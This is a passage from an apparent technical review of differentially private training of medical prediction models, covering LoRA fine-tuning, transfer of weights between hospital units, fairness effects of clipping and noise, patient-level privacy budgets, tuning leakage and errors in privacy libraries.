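The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights that receive it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps this number down by freezing the received weights and training a small correction to each layer. If $W_0$ is the frozen table of weights in a layer and $x$ its input, the new output is

$$W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

Here $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them to the size of the output, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, but with $r = 16$ the correction has 61,440. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the one the unit received.

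In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' network, LoRA reduced the number of trained weights from 49.5 million to 2.2 million. With the same noise multiplier and the same clipping limit on each radiograph's contribution, the noise vector is then just over a fifth as long.

The group tested LoRA in two collections, at epsilons of up to 1 and up to 6. It beat training all the weights in 11 of 12 comparisons. The following results are for the ordinary radiograph weights at the strictest budget:

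| Collection | All weights, noise | LoRA, noise | All weights, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.905 | 0.925 | 0.943 |
| CheXpert | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.835 |

LoRA recovered about half of the loss in both. Training only the final layer of 3,845 weights is even simpler and beat full training in 10 of 12 comparisons, but its average gain over all starting points was 0.021, compared with 0.043 for LoRA. Networks that started from random weights stayed close to guessing with either method. This makes sense, because LoRA reduces the noise but depends mostly on what the frozen weights have already learned. The group did not test LoRA on the private radiograph weights, so its benefit when both hospitals add noise is unknown.

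### Emergency department weights in intensive care

Another experiment tested the fine-tuned models on data from hospitals that had contributed nothing to fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned on four of the five collections together and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each collection. At the strictest privacy budget, the ordinary radiograph weights averaged 0.765, against 0.673 for DINOv3 and 0.629 for ImageNet, and scored highest on four of the five collections.

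The exception was UKA-CXR, from Aachen, Germany, the only collection made up mainly of intensive care radiographs. The radiograph starting weights were trained on images of patients at an emergency department in Boston. In the held-out test on Aachen, these weights scored 0.662, slightly below ImageNet's 0.674. The private version scored 0.616 and DINOv3 scored 0.617.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on how closely the sender's care setting resembles the receiver's, not only on whether both use chest radiographs. If so, the emergency department's weights may not be the best choice for an intensive care unit, even if the two share a hospital and an X-ray machine.

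However, this result is limited evidence about fine-tuning, because the training used no Aachen radiographs. When the researchers privately fine-tuned on Aachen's own radiographs at the same budget, the emergency department weights scored 0.835, compared with 0.799 for DINOv3 and 0.732 for ImageNet. An intensive care unit with enough patients of its own could still do well by starting from the emergency department weights. But their lead over DINOv3 was only 0.036 in Aachen, compared with at least 0.089 in the other four collections, so the mismatch may have reduced their benefit there too.

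The experiment also can't isolate the care setting as the cause. Aachen is in a different country from all the other collections, and its labels came from radiologists' structured grading, whereas software extracted the Boston labels from written reports. Without noise, the emergency department weights scored higher in the held-out test, 0.726 to 0.713, which a simple mismatch wouldn't explain. The reversal under noise could be partly chance, since it comes from a single training run for each starting point.

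*Contrastive Representation Learning Helps Cross-Institutional Knowledge Transfer* (Liu, Ramnarayan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a transfer between units, though it added no noise. It studied two children's intensive care units, one general and one where 85% of patients had heart conditions. The models used hourly records to predict whether a child would need the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. The general unit's weights, used unchanged in the cardiac unit, gave an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.785 for a model trained there. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the transferred model's AUROC to 0.768. The best method first trained the network to predict how a patient's record continues, then fine-tuned it, and reached 0.788.

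Freezing the main part of the network worked much less well. With only 5% of the cardiac unit's training data, the best method scored 0.736 when all the weights could change and 0.510 when only the final part could. This is a problem for private fine-tuning between specialised units, because noise does less harm when fewer weights are trained, but a large difference between the units' patients may require changing many. LoRA could be a reasonable compromise because it adjusts every layer a little, but this has yet to be tested on intensive care records.

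### Results by age and sex

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also scored men, women and three age groups separately. At the strictest privacy budget, the gap between the best and worst age groups averaged 0.036 to 0.072, depending on the starting weights, while the gap between the sexes averaged at most 0.019. Scores were worst for people aged 70 or over in 20 of the 25 combinations of collection and starting weights.

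The next table shows the average AUROC in whichever of the five groups did worst.

| Starting weights | Worst group, epsilon up to 1 | Loss due to private training |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 0.782 | 0.059 |
| Radiographs, private | 0.697 | 0.093 |
| DINOv3 | 0.663 | 0.156 |
| ImageNet | 0.613 | 0.177 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.114 |

Good starting weights therefore help both the average patient and the worst-served patients. But protecting the sender's patients reduces performance for the receiver's worst-served group by 0.085, compared with an average reduction of 0.049.

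The size of the gap between groups can be misleading. Networks that started from random weights had the narrowest age gap, 0.036, because they performed close to chance for everyone. The figures for VinDr-CXR are also weak evidence, since 84% of its test radiographs had no recorded age and only 69 came from people known to be 70 or over.

### How far to trust the comparison

The most obvious flaw is that the training settings differed between starting points. When all the weights were trained privately, the runs that started from the two sets of radiograph weights used half the step size of the others. A smaller step adds less noise to the model, so this could explain some of their lead.

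Differences in step size probably don't explain most of the radiograph weights' lead over the ImageNet weights. In the LoRA runs, all starting points used the same step size, and the radiograph weights still did better. Averaged over the two collections and two budgets, their lead was about 0.09 with LoRA, compared with 0.17 with full training.

The starting weights also differed in more than the type of image. The radiograph weights were trained on the same five findings the receiving hospitals wanted to recognise, so a hospital predicting a different outcome might gain less from them. DINOv3 and ImageNet differ in both the number of images and the training method, which makes it hard to say how much self-supervision itself helped. The group could not test self-supervised training on radiographs because it had no such model that fitted the network.

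Random weights are a poor baseline here because training from them reached only 0.639 even without noise. As in the group's 2023 study, only the runs without noise used randomly flipped and rotated training images.

The researchers trained each configuration once, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test patients but not random variation between training runs. This omission hardly matters for a difference of 0.15, but it does for one of 0.01. The privacy guarantees apply per radiograph, not per patient.

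The published code also fixes the random seed for the noise. A hospital that reuses the code must change the seed and keep the new one secret. The published seed doesn't endanger anyone in the study, because the code comes without trained weights.

### When the "public" data are patients

Research on private fine-tuning usually treats the data used to train the starting weights as public and leaves it out of the privacy calculation. Starting from pretrained weights can greatly improve accuracy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, cite a network for recognising everyday objects that reached 39.2% accuracy when trained from scratch at an epsilon of 8. Another, pretrained on 4 billion web images, reached 86.8% at an epsilon of 1.

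Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model privacy-preserving when noise was added only during fine-tuning. This noise gives the people in the pretraining data "absolutely no privacy", and the model can still memorize and reveal their data. If one of them finds their data in a supposedly private model, the only honest explanation is that nobody considered their data worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues worry that such cases would damage trust in other uses of differential privacy, such as in a census.

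The objection was about data that anyone can find on the web. It is stronger for hospital weights, because the patients never published anything. Researchers can get the Boston radiographs only after training in research ethics and signing an agreement, and the hospital's review board waived individual consent. Such a collection is public only in the sense that researchers can get access to it, which doesn't mean the patients wanted it shared.

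*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a general pattern in which greater similarity between the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets raises expected accuracy but makes it more doubtful that the pretraining data isn't sensitive. Weights from a hospital with similar patients are therefore the most useful and also the hardest to justify treating as public.

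Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests reflect real uses. A common test privately fine-tunes an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet already contains every CIFAR-10 category, so the model learns little new from the private data. They asked for tests on data that are actually sensitive. The chest radiograph study partly meets that request, and it confirms their suspicion that weights trained on everyday images transfer less well under private fine-tuning than the standard tests suggest.

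Publishing a fine-tuned copy of weights that are already public, such as the Alberta weights that Mutnuri and colleagues published, adds no risk for the original patients unless they are also in the receiving unit's data, because an attacker can already download the original weights. This reasoning doesn't apply when one hospital sends weights to another in confidence and the receiver later publishes a fine-tuned version that it describes as private. The receiver should then state separate privacy guarantees for the sending hospital's patients and its own, and say plainly if the sending hospital's patients have none.

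### Starting weights without patients

For small tables of patient data, a unit may be able to avoid the problem. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, October 2026) presents PrivTab, a model pretrained entirely on simulated tables. Its starting weights contain no information about real people, so only the unit's own patients need protection.

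PrivTab also requires no fine-tuning. The unit gives the model a table of past patients and their outcomes, which the model condenses into a fixed-size summary in a single pass. Each patient's row adds a vector of limited length to the summary, and the model then adds noise, much as DP-SGD does with gradients. Later predictions use only the noisy summary, so they cause no further privacy loss. The unit could send this summary to another unit in place of trained weights.

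The noise has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{2\sqrt{HmL}}{\mu}$$

where $m = 128$ is the number of vectors in the summary, $L = 3$ the number of layers that read the patients' rows, and $H$ the number of parallel calculations in each layer. The privacy parameter $\mu$ plays the same role as $1/\sigma$ in the trade-off curve for a single noisy release. With a delta of 0.00001, a $\mu$ of 0.4 corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.6. The guarantee compares tables in which one row has been replaced, which is stricter than leaving a row out.

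The noise doesn't depend on the number of patients, but the sum of their contributions grows as the number of patients does. A larger table therefore gives a clearer summary, and small units still lose more accuracy for the same privacy.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared PrivTab with a logistic regression and a small neural network, both trained with noise, on 33 public datasets. PrivTab was more accurate at strong and moderate privacy levels (epsilon below about 2.4), and the neural network matched it at weaker levels. PrivTab's advantage over the neural network was largest on small datasets, which matter most here. PrivTab processed a dataset in about 10 milliseconds, while the other two methods took minutes. It also avoids the hidden privacy loss that comes from trying out settings on the unit's patient records.

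They then ran a likelihood ratio attack on 1,014 records from a maternal health dataset and scored each record separately. For two similar models without noise, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, the attack identified the most exposed record with almost 100% accuracy. For PrivTab, its accuracy was much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. At a $\mu$ of 0.4, the guarantee limits the attack's AUROC to 0.61 for any record.

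A unit also has to put its measurements on a common scale without revealing them. For five datasets, including one on diabetes and the maternal health records, the group had a language model propose a plausible range for each measurement from public descriptions alone. The group then calculated the averages and spreads with added noise and counted this towards the total privacy budget. PrivTab still ranked first overall.

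The model predicts categories, such as death or survival, but not quantities, such as length of stay. Its guarantee assumes one row per person, so a unit would have to combine each patient's repeated stays before using it. The tested version accepts at most 120 inputs. Its simulated training tables had at least 100 rows, so the Florida unit, with 51 stays, falls outside the model's training range. The group did not test the model on hourly intensive care records or on patients from a second hospital.

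## Which patients lose accuracy

An average loss of 0.02 in AUROC can mean that every patient gets slightly worse predictions or that a few patients get much worse ones. DP-SGD can cause the second, because clipping and noise both reduce accuracy most for groups that are small and hard to predict.

### How clipping and noise affect a rare group

In ordinary training, patients whom the model predicts badly tend to have large gradients. This lets a small group with large errors shift the weights in its favor, but clipping removes much of that effect.

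Suppose a batch contains 95 patients with common conditions and 5 with a rare one. The model already predicts the common group fairly well but the rare group badly, so the gradient has a length of 1 for each patient in the common group and 4 for each patient in the rare group. For simplicity, all gradients within a group point in the same direction. The clipping limit is 1 and the noise multiplier is 1.1.

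| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 95 | 5 |
| Summed gradient before clipping | 95 | 20 |
| Share before clipping | 83% | 17% |
| Summed gradient after clipping | 95 | 5 |
| Share after clipping | 95% | 5% |
| Clipped sum divided by the noise | 86 | 4.5 |

Clipping leaves the common group's sum at 95 and cuts the rare group's sum to a quarter, from 20 to 5. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1.1, which is about 1% of the common group's sum but more than a fifth of the rare group's. If the batch included only one rare patient, the noise would typically be about as large as that patient's contribution.

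Clipping can even turn a step that would have helped the rare group into one that harms it. Suppose each common patient's gradient also pushes by 0.1 against the direction that would help the rare group. Before clipping, the rare group's gradients total 20 in that direction and the common patients' total 9.5 against it, so the step improves predictions for the rare group. Clipping reduces the rare group's total to 5 but leaves the common patients' at 9.5, so the step makes those predictions worse.

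In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) observed this effect with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, so a batch of 256 images held two or three. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient of the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. The network eventually recognised 97% of the 8s. It recognised 93% when trained with clipping alone or noise alone, and 77% with both at an epsilon of 6.23. With both, accuracy on the 2s fell from 99% to 98%.

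Longer training didn't close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it, but used more of the privacy budget. Factors other than group size also mattered. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to classify photographs of plants and animals, it did well on reptiles with and without noise, although reptiles were fairly rare in the data.

A lower clipping limit may help in some cases. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports that with a lower limit, the accuracy gap appears only at stricter privacy levels, because less noise is needed. In the example above, halving the limit would halve the noise and both groups' sums, so it would not help. A lower limit should help more when most gradients are already well below the current one.

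### An early study in which everyone lost

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in 21,877 intensive care stays from one Boston hospital and 112,120 chest radiographs from a public collection. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict death in intensive care, a stay of more than three days, or the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. The table gives the AUROC, with epsilon in brackets.

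| Task and model | No noise | Very loose budget | Stricter budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, regression | 0.82 | 0.76 (350,000) | 0.60 (3.5) |
| Death, recurrent network | 0.79 | 0.59 (159,000) | 0.53 (2.7) |
| Long stay, regression | 0.69 | 0.66 (350,000) | 0.60 (3.5) |
| Blood pressure drugs, regression | 0.90 | 0.87 (16 million) | 0.77 (0.9) |
| Chest radiographs, 14 findings | 0.84 | 0.51 (174,000) | 0.49 (0.8) |

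Among the three intensive care tasks, accuracy fell most for predicting death, the only rare outcome. But the accuracy gap between white and Black patients did not widen. Without noise, the regression that predicted death had an AUROC 0.04 higher for white patients than for Black patients. At the stricter privacy budget, its AUROC was 0.02 higher for Black patients.

This is not good news for Black patients, because the model had become poor for everyone. At the stricter budget, the two groups had identical rates of flagged patients, detected deaths and false alarms, to three decimal places, as would happen if the model flagged nobody. The chest radiograph networks that started from random weights had a narrow age gap for a similar reason. A hospital should therefore check each group's accuracy with and without noise, as well as the gap between groups.

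Suriyakumar and colleagues also estimated how much each training patient influenced the predictions for others. Without noise, patients who had died were the most helpful group for predicting death, but with the stricter privacy budget, survivors were. For Black test patients, the most helpful group changed from Black to white training patients. This fits how clipping works, since it caps each person's influence and so favours the larger group. However, the estimates are very imprecise, and Black patients' average influence on Black test patients was still more helpful than white patients'. Only about 1,700 of the stays were by Black patients, of whom roughly 80 died.

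The collapse probably came more from the training setup than from differential privacy. An epsilon of 174,000 requires little noise, yet the radiograph network trained with it did no better than guessing. That network used settings from earlier work that added no noise, and the recurrent network kept batch normalisation, which is incompatible with computing a separate gradient for each patient.

### Large imaging studies with small gaps

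Later work on images had much better results. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 153,502 chest radiographs from Aachen and tested them on another 39,809. The networks started from weights trained on Boston radiographs. Epsilon, calculated per radiograph, ranged from 0.29 to 7.89. The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight findings.

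| Patients | Training radiographs | No noise | Epsilon 7.89 | Epsilon 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Women | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

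Men and women lost about the same amount of accuracy. Patients under 30, the smallest age group, lost the least, probably because their radiographs are easier to read. At the strictest privacy budget, they lost about 0.05, while patients over 70 lost about 0.07. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 0.03 to 0.05, a modest added disadvantage for older patients.

The second dataset was much smaller, with 975 abdominal CT scans for training a model to detect pancreatic cancer. The model did not start from pretrained weights. At an epsilon of 8, the overall loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. At an epsilon of 1.06, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.967 for men and from 0.990 to 0.935 for women, the smaller group. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues saw no trend by sex in their main fairness measure, the difference in accuracy between groups, but women appear to have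 lost more when performance is measured by AUROC.

Accuracy and AUROC also rank the age groups differently. At an epsilon of 0.29, accuracy was 9.5 percentage points lower in the second-oldest quarter of patients than in the others, compared with 0.3 points without noise. The youngest quarter had the highest accuracy, but the oldest had the highest AUROC. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off and on how many patients in each group have cancer.

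Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) also found little added disparity in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They took a network trained on 14 million everyday images and fine-tuned it privately on two large collections of chest radiographs. At an epsilon of 8, the AUROC fell from 0.900 without noise to 0.892 on one collection, and from 0.811 to 0.795 on the other.

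Berrada and colleagues then compared groups defined by combinations of age, sex and race, averaging over 20 training runs. On average, noise did not widen the gap between a group and the whole population, whatever the group's size. But the results varied more for small groups, and the researchers warn that a group may need some minimum size for this to hold.

### Why the studies disagree

The number of patients explains part of the difference. The smallest age group in Aachen had 4,279 training radiographs, while a small unit may have only a few dozen deaths in its training data.

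Pretraining probably also affects which patients lose accuracy. If a received model already predicts rare patients fairly well, their gradients are smaller and clipping removes less. In the Aachen data, pretraining seemed to help mainly the under-represented groups. In the 2024 study, the clearest signs of unequal accuracy loss came from the CT scans, where the networks were not pretrained.

None of the diagnoses in the Aachen radiographs was truly rare, since even the least common appeared in about 6.5% of the test images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy for a diagnosis was unrelated to its number of examples (a correlation of 0.06) and somewhat larger for diagnoses that were already hard to predict. With only eight diagnoses, though, they could easily have missed a fairly strong link with the number of examples.

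These studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Noise does not necessarily widen the accuracy gaps between large demographic groups when a model starts from good weights and trains on tens of thousands of images. This is little evidence that the same holds for a small intensive care unit, where the data are tables of measurements and the outcomes are rare.

Few other studies have checked which patients lose accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five of their 74 studies as examining fairness under differential privacy, though the list is incomplete because it leaves out both Suriyakumar and Berrada. Three of the five come from Tayebi Arasteh's group, and only one looked at race. One of the five, on speech disorders, found that noise harmed some age groups disproportionately.

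### The most exposed patients

Knolle and colleagues' audit found that membership risk was highest among patients from groups with few people in the training data. These patients have the most to gain from added noise, but it may also hide what a model needs to learn about people like them.

The patients whom the noise protects are usually not the ones who get worse predictions. When one unit sends weights to another, the noise may protect a patient with a rare disease in the sending unit but make predictions less accurate for a later patient with the same disease in the receiving unit. The sending unit could easily miss this loss of accuracy if it tests the model only on its own patients.

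Private training may also protect rare patients less than common ones. The stated epsilon is a worst-case limit, and people whose data produce smaller gradients get more protection than it guarantees. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated an epsilon for each example in a set of everyday photographs. A higher epsilon means weaker protection, and the average was 44.2% higher for the class with the lowest accuracy than for the class with the highest, although every example was still within the stated limit.

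No published study seems to have measured both membership risk and the accuracy lost to private training in the same groups of patients. Askari and Golnari (2026) came close in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, but they trained without noise. They used networks to turn chest radiographs into lists of numbers, trained small classifiers on those numbers, and ran a likelihood ratio attack on the classifiers. They also measured how often the classifiers labeled sick patients as healthy.

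How strongly the numbers reflected a patient's age, sex or race barely predicted that patient's membership risk. The most exposed patients tended to have many findings, rare findings or unusual images. Removing most of the easily readable demographic information barely changed one attack's AUROC, from 0.698 to 0.700, but it cut the excess rate of missed disease in patients under 40 from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

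Askari and Golnari suggest that the most exposed patients are not necessarily in the groups whose diseases a model most often misses. This is plausible for demographic groups. But patients with rare findings are also the ones for whom clipping should reduce accuracy most, and a comparison by age and sex could miss them.

In one comparison, using a simpler model, a linear classifier, reduced the share of highly exposed patients from 59.6% to 1.4% with no loss of average accuracy. However, it offers no formal privacy guarantee, and some patients remained exposed.

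### Attempts to even out the loss

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, proposed a separate clipping limit for each group. In the example with 95 and 5 patients, a limit of 4 for the rare group would restore its sum to 20 and return the group to its original share of the step. But the noise would then have to hide a contribution of 4 instead of 1, so the same privacy guarantee would need four times as much noise. The rare group's sum would still be only 4.5 times the noise, and the common group's would fall from 86 times the noise to 22 times.

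Training on extra copies of rare patients has a similar problem, because each copy adds to that patient's influence and the usual privacy calculation doesn't account for this.

Other researchers have tried to equalise privacy instead. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) presents a version of DP-SGD that narrows the differences in leakage between groups. On two image datasets, it lowered accuracy by about 2%, on top of the 2% already lost with ordinary DP-SGD. Making accuracy more equal can also make privacy less equal. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) cites experiments in which fairness constraints on private models increased the privacy loss of some groups.

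A hospital could also give rare patients less privacy protection. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this because it could deepen existing bias and mistrust among minority patients. These patients would have to choose between a model that might reveal their history and one that leads to worse care.

More patients with the rare condition would help with both problems. If the training data and the batches were ten times as large, the rare group's clipped sum would rise from 5 to 50 while the noise and the privacy guarantee stayed the same. Few units could find that many patients on their own, which is a good reason to train with other hospitals.

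## What a stated privacy budget covers

A stated epsilon and delta describe one training run and one kind of change to its data. They leave out a patient's other records, other models trained on the same patient's data, and software errors. Any of these can make the real guarantee much weaker than the stated one.

### Record, patient or hospital

The unit of privacy is the item whose addition or removal the guarantee covers. It can be a record (such as an admission or an image), a patient or a whole hospital.

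Several of the clinical studies protect only single records. The 2026 fine-tuning study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected single radiographs, but its Aachen collection holds 193,361 radiographs of 54,176 patients, about 3.6 per patient. Pfohl and colleagues also protected single records, although a patient could have several hospital admissions.

Suppose a hospital guarantees an epsilon of 1 for each radiograph, and one patient has four of them. Let $D_0$ be the dataset with all four and $D_4$ the dataset with none. Removing the radiographs one at a time applies the guarantee four times in a row:

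$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{4\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_4) \in S] + (1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + e^{3\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

For four radiographs, the patient's epsilon is therefore 4, and delta is about 31 times its value for one radiograph. *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler and looser rule that multiplies delta by $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$ for $k$ records. For four radiographs that is $4e^3$, or about 80, so a delta of 0.00001 becomes 0.0008. In a unit with 5,000 patients, this is more than one divided by the number of patients, which is 0.0002.

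If the hospital adds Gaussian noise only once, the privacy loss for a patient with four radiographs can be calculated directly. All four share the same noise, so the patient's data can shift the result four times as far as a single radiograph could. This has the same effect as cutting the noise multiplier from 3.73 to 0.93. With delta held at 0.00001, epsilon rises from 1 to about 4.7. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members could correctly flag at most 10.5% of patients with four radiographs, compared with 2.0% of patients with one.

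The guarantee weakens quickly as a patient's number of records grows. In an example from Kato and colleagues, a training run with an epsilon of 2.85 per record has an epsilon of 2,100 for a person with 32 records and 11,400 for a person with 64. These are upper limits, and the true privacy loss is probably lower, but even an epsilon of 210 would give no meaningful guarantee. An intensive care patient who has a radiograph every day reaches 32 records in about a month.

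Hospital-level privacy comes from work on phones, where one device usually belongs to one person. Fang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised, Collaborative, and Privacy-preserving Machine Learning for Multi-Hospital Data*, argue that hospitals need patient-level protection instead, because each holds many people's data. Even hiding a hospital's whole contribution doesn't fully protect a patient with records at two hospitals.

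### Guarantees for whole patients

Within one unit, a patient-level guarantee needs a small change to DP-SGD. The software picks patients instead of radiographs for each batch, combines the gradients from all of a patient's radiographs and clips the result once. A patient with 20 radiographs then has no more influence than a patient with one. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say a patient-level guarantee would have needed this change, but their software, Opacus, samples and clips single examples. One of their five collections also has no patient identifiers, so they could not have grouped its radiographs by patient.

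Keeping one record per patient is simpler still. Fang and colleagues used Canadian hospital records to predict deaths, including only each patient's latest visit and adding the number of earlier visits as an input. They identified patients by health insurance number and left out anyone without one. Using one visit per patient gives a patient-level guarantee with ordinary DP-SGD, but it discards most of the history of people who are often in hospital, who may be the most important patients for a model to learn about.

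To protect a patient across hospitals, a privacy guarantee has to limit the patient's combined influence at all sites. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) gives each hospital its own record-level guarantee and assumes that each person has at most one record in the whole network. That assumption is strong for neighbouring hospitals and implausible for units of the same hospital.

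Kato and colleagues drop this assumption. Each site computes one update per patient, clips it and multiplies it by a weight, and a patient's weights across all sites add up to 1. If a patient has records in intensive care and on a ward, each unit might use a weight of 1/2, so the two updates together can't exceed the usual clipping limit, however many records the patient has. The noise therefore only has to mask one ordinary contribution per patient. For a given patient-level budget, Kato and colleagues report much better accuracy than from limiting the number of records and using the group privacy rule.

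The method requires patient identifiers that match across sites, and it assumes that the sites follow the protocol and don't collude. Matching patients is hard between separate hospitals but should be much easier within one, where the units often share a patient number.

### Patients in several training sets

Budgets add up only for patients who are in more than one training set. If three units share no patients and each releases weights with an epsilon of 1, every patient's epsilon is still 1. But someone who arrives through the emergency department, moves to intensive care and recovers on a ward may be in all three training sets. That patient's epsilon can then add up to 3, with three times the delta. Each unit can report its own budget correctly without knowing the total, so the hospital needs one record of who was in each training set and the epsilon and delta of each release.

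Adding the units' privacy budgets gives a worst-case total. If the hospital knows how much noise each unit used, it can calculate a tighter total, because the units' noise is independent and the patient's combined signal grows only with the square root of the number of releases. The next table assumes a single noisy release each time, with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001.

| Releases that include the patient | Epsilons added | Calculated together |
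|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.7 |

The second column also adds the deltas, while the third keeps delta at 0.00001. The privacy loss from sixteen releases is about the same as the loss for four radiographs in one release.

A unit that releases a retrained model every three months makes sixteen releases in four years. Each version adds to the privacy loss of patients who stay in the training data throughout, even if it replaces the last, because a receiving unit can keep the old files. The unit can avoid this by starting from its latest released weights and training only on patients whose data it has not used before. For earlier patients, the new version is then a further calculation on weights the unit has already released, so it adds no privacy loss. However, the model may lose some of what it learned from them.

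Separate budgets cause another problem when several sites train together. Fang and colleagues point out that sites with higher sampling rates use up their budgets sooner. Late in training, only one site may remain, and the shared model may forget what it learned from the others. In a cycle of units, the smaller units would typically drop out first.

### Privacy spent on choosing settings

Hospitals usually train a private model several times with different clipping limits, step sizes and noise levels, then keep the settings that work best on held-out patients. The choice of settings can itself leak data, as Sopa and Avella Medina (2025) explain in *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization*. If a clipping limit of 10 beats a limit of 1 only because of one unusual patient, publishing the chosen limit reveals something about that patient.

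The safest calculation treats every trial as a release and adds up the epsilons. In their pooled experiment, Pfohl and colleagues searched over three noise multipliers and three clipping limits, or nine combinations before counting any other settings. Nine runs at an epsilon of 1 each would have a total epsilon of 9. The real total would be far higher because one of the multipliers was 0.1, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. Publishing only the winning model probably leaks much less, but simple addition can't show that.

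*Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) describes a better method by Liu and Talwar, in which the number of trials is random. If each trial has an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, the whole search has an epsilon of 3. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) reports that with a later method by Papernot and Steinke, the budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of repetitions.

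Some projects decide how accurate the model must be and then look for the strictest privacy budget that allows it, as the South Korean depression network did. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal method for this. The method at most doubles the original budget, and that covers the search for good settings, including the budget itself.

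Most studies leave the privacy loss from tuning settings on patient data out of their stated budget. *DC-SGD* (2025) notes that counting it favours methods with fewer settings to tune. A hospital can avoid this loss by choosing settings on public or simulated data, or by copying another hospital's, but those settings may suit its own patients badly.

The privacy budget stated for DP-SGD covers only the patients whose data it trains on. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used separate validation radiographs to choose the best epoch and the cut-offs for each finding, without adding noise to either choice. The stated epsilon therefore doesn't cover the validation patients, although a few published numbers are unlikely to reveal much about any of them.

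### How software draws the batches

Much of the software in use shuffles patient records into batches, but the usual method of calculating the privacy budget assumes independent sampling. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), developers often report the guarantee for independent sampling even when their software shuffles.

In the unit with 5,000 patients, one pass through the data has 50 batches, and each patient has a 2% chance of being in any given batch. Independent sampling leaves a given patient out of the entire pass 36% of the time, while shuffling puts every patient in exactly one batch. If the noise were tiny, an attacker could spot the patient's contribution in every shuffled pass but in only 64% of the independently sampled ones. The accountant's calculation relies on uncertainty about whether the patient was in the pass at all, which shuffling removes.

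Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, found that the gap between the two guarantees can be substantial and advised caution in reporting budgets for shuffled training. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended this work to training with several passes and built a way to sample independently on very large datasets. A hospital unit with a few thousand patients doesn't need that method, because its software can draw one random number per patient at each step.

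### Errors in privacy software

Even a correctly calculated privacy budget describes only what the software was supposed to do. Software often behaves differently in practice, and a 2026 audit by Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. They ran each program on two datasets that differed by one record, using the same random numbers, and replaced the noisy results of the second run with those of the first. Any other difference between the runs meant that private data had affected the program without the protection of noise. They also checked whether one record could change a calculation by more than the program allowed for.

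| Library | Examples of what the audit found |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | A calculation used the original data instead of the version with outliers limited |
| Synthcity | One combination of settings reduced the noise to zero |
| Diffprivlib | Linear regression used only the lower end of a measurement's range to set the noise |
| MOSTLY AI | Two steps each spent the full budget, but the program counted it once |
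| dpmm | The program took the range of possible values directly from private data |
| Opacus | The exact number of training records affected the model without any noise |

Some of these errors could easily matter in a hospital. Diffprivlib's logistic regression builds its list of possible outcomes from the training data. If only one patient had a rare diagnosis, its presence in the list would reveal that somebody in the unit had it. Missing values may also go unclipped, because checking whether a missing value is above a limit typically returns "no". Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested for this, only Google's handled missing values consistently.

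The audit found no violations in the tested parts of several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, which both offer DP-SGD. This doesn't prove that the libraries are correct, because the audit covered only particular datasets and code paths and stopped at the first error in each program.

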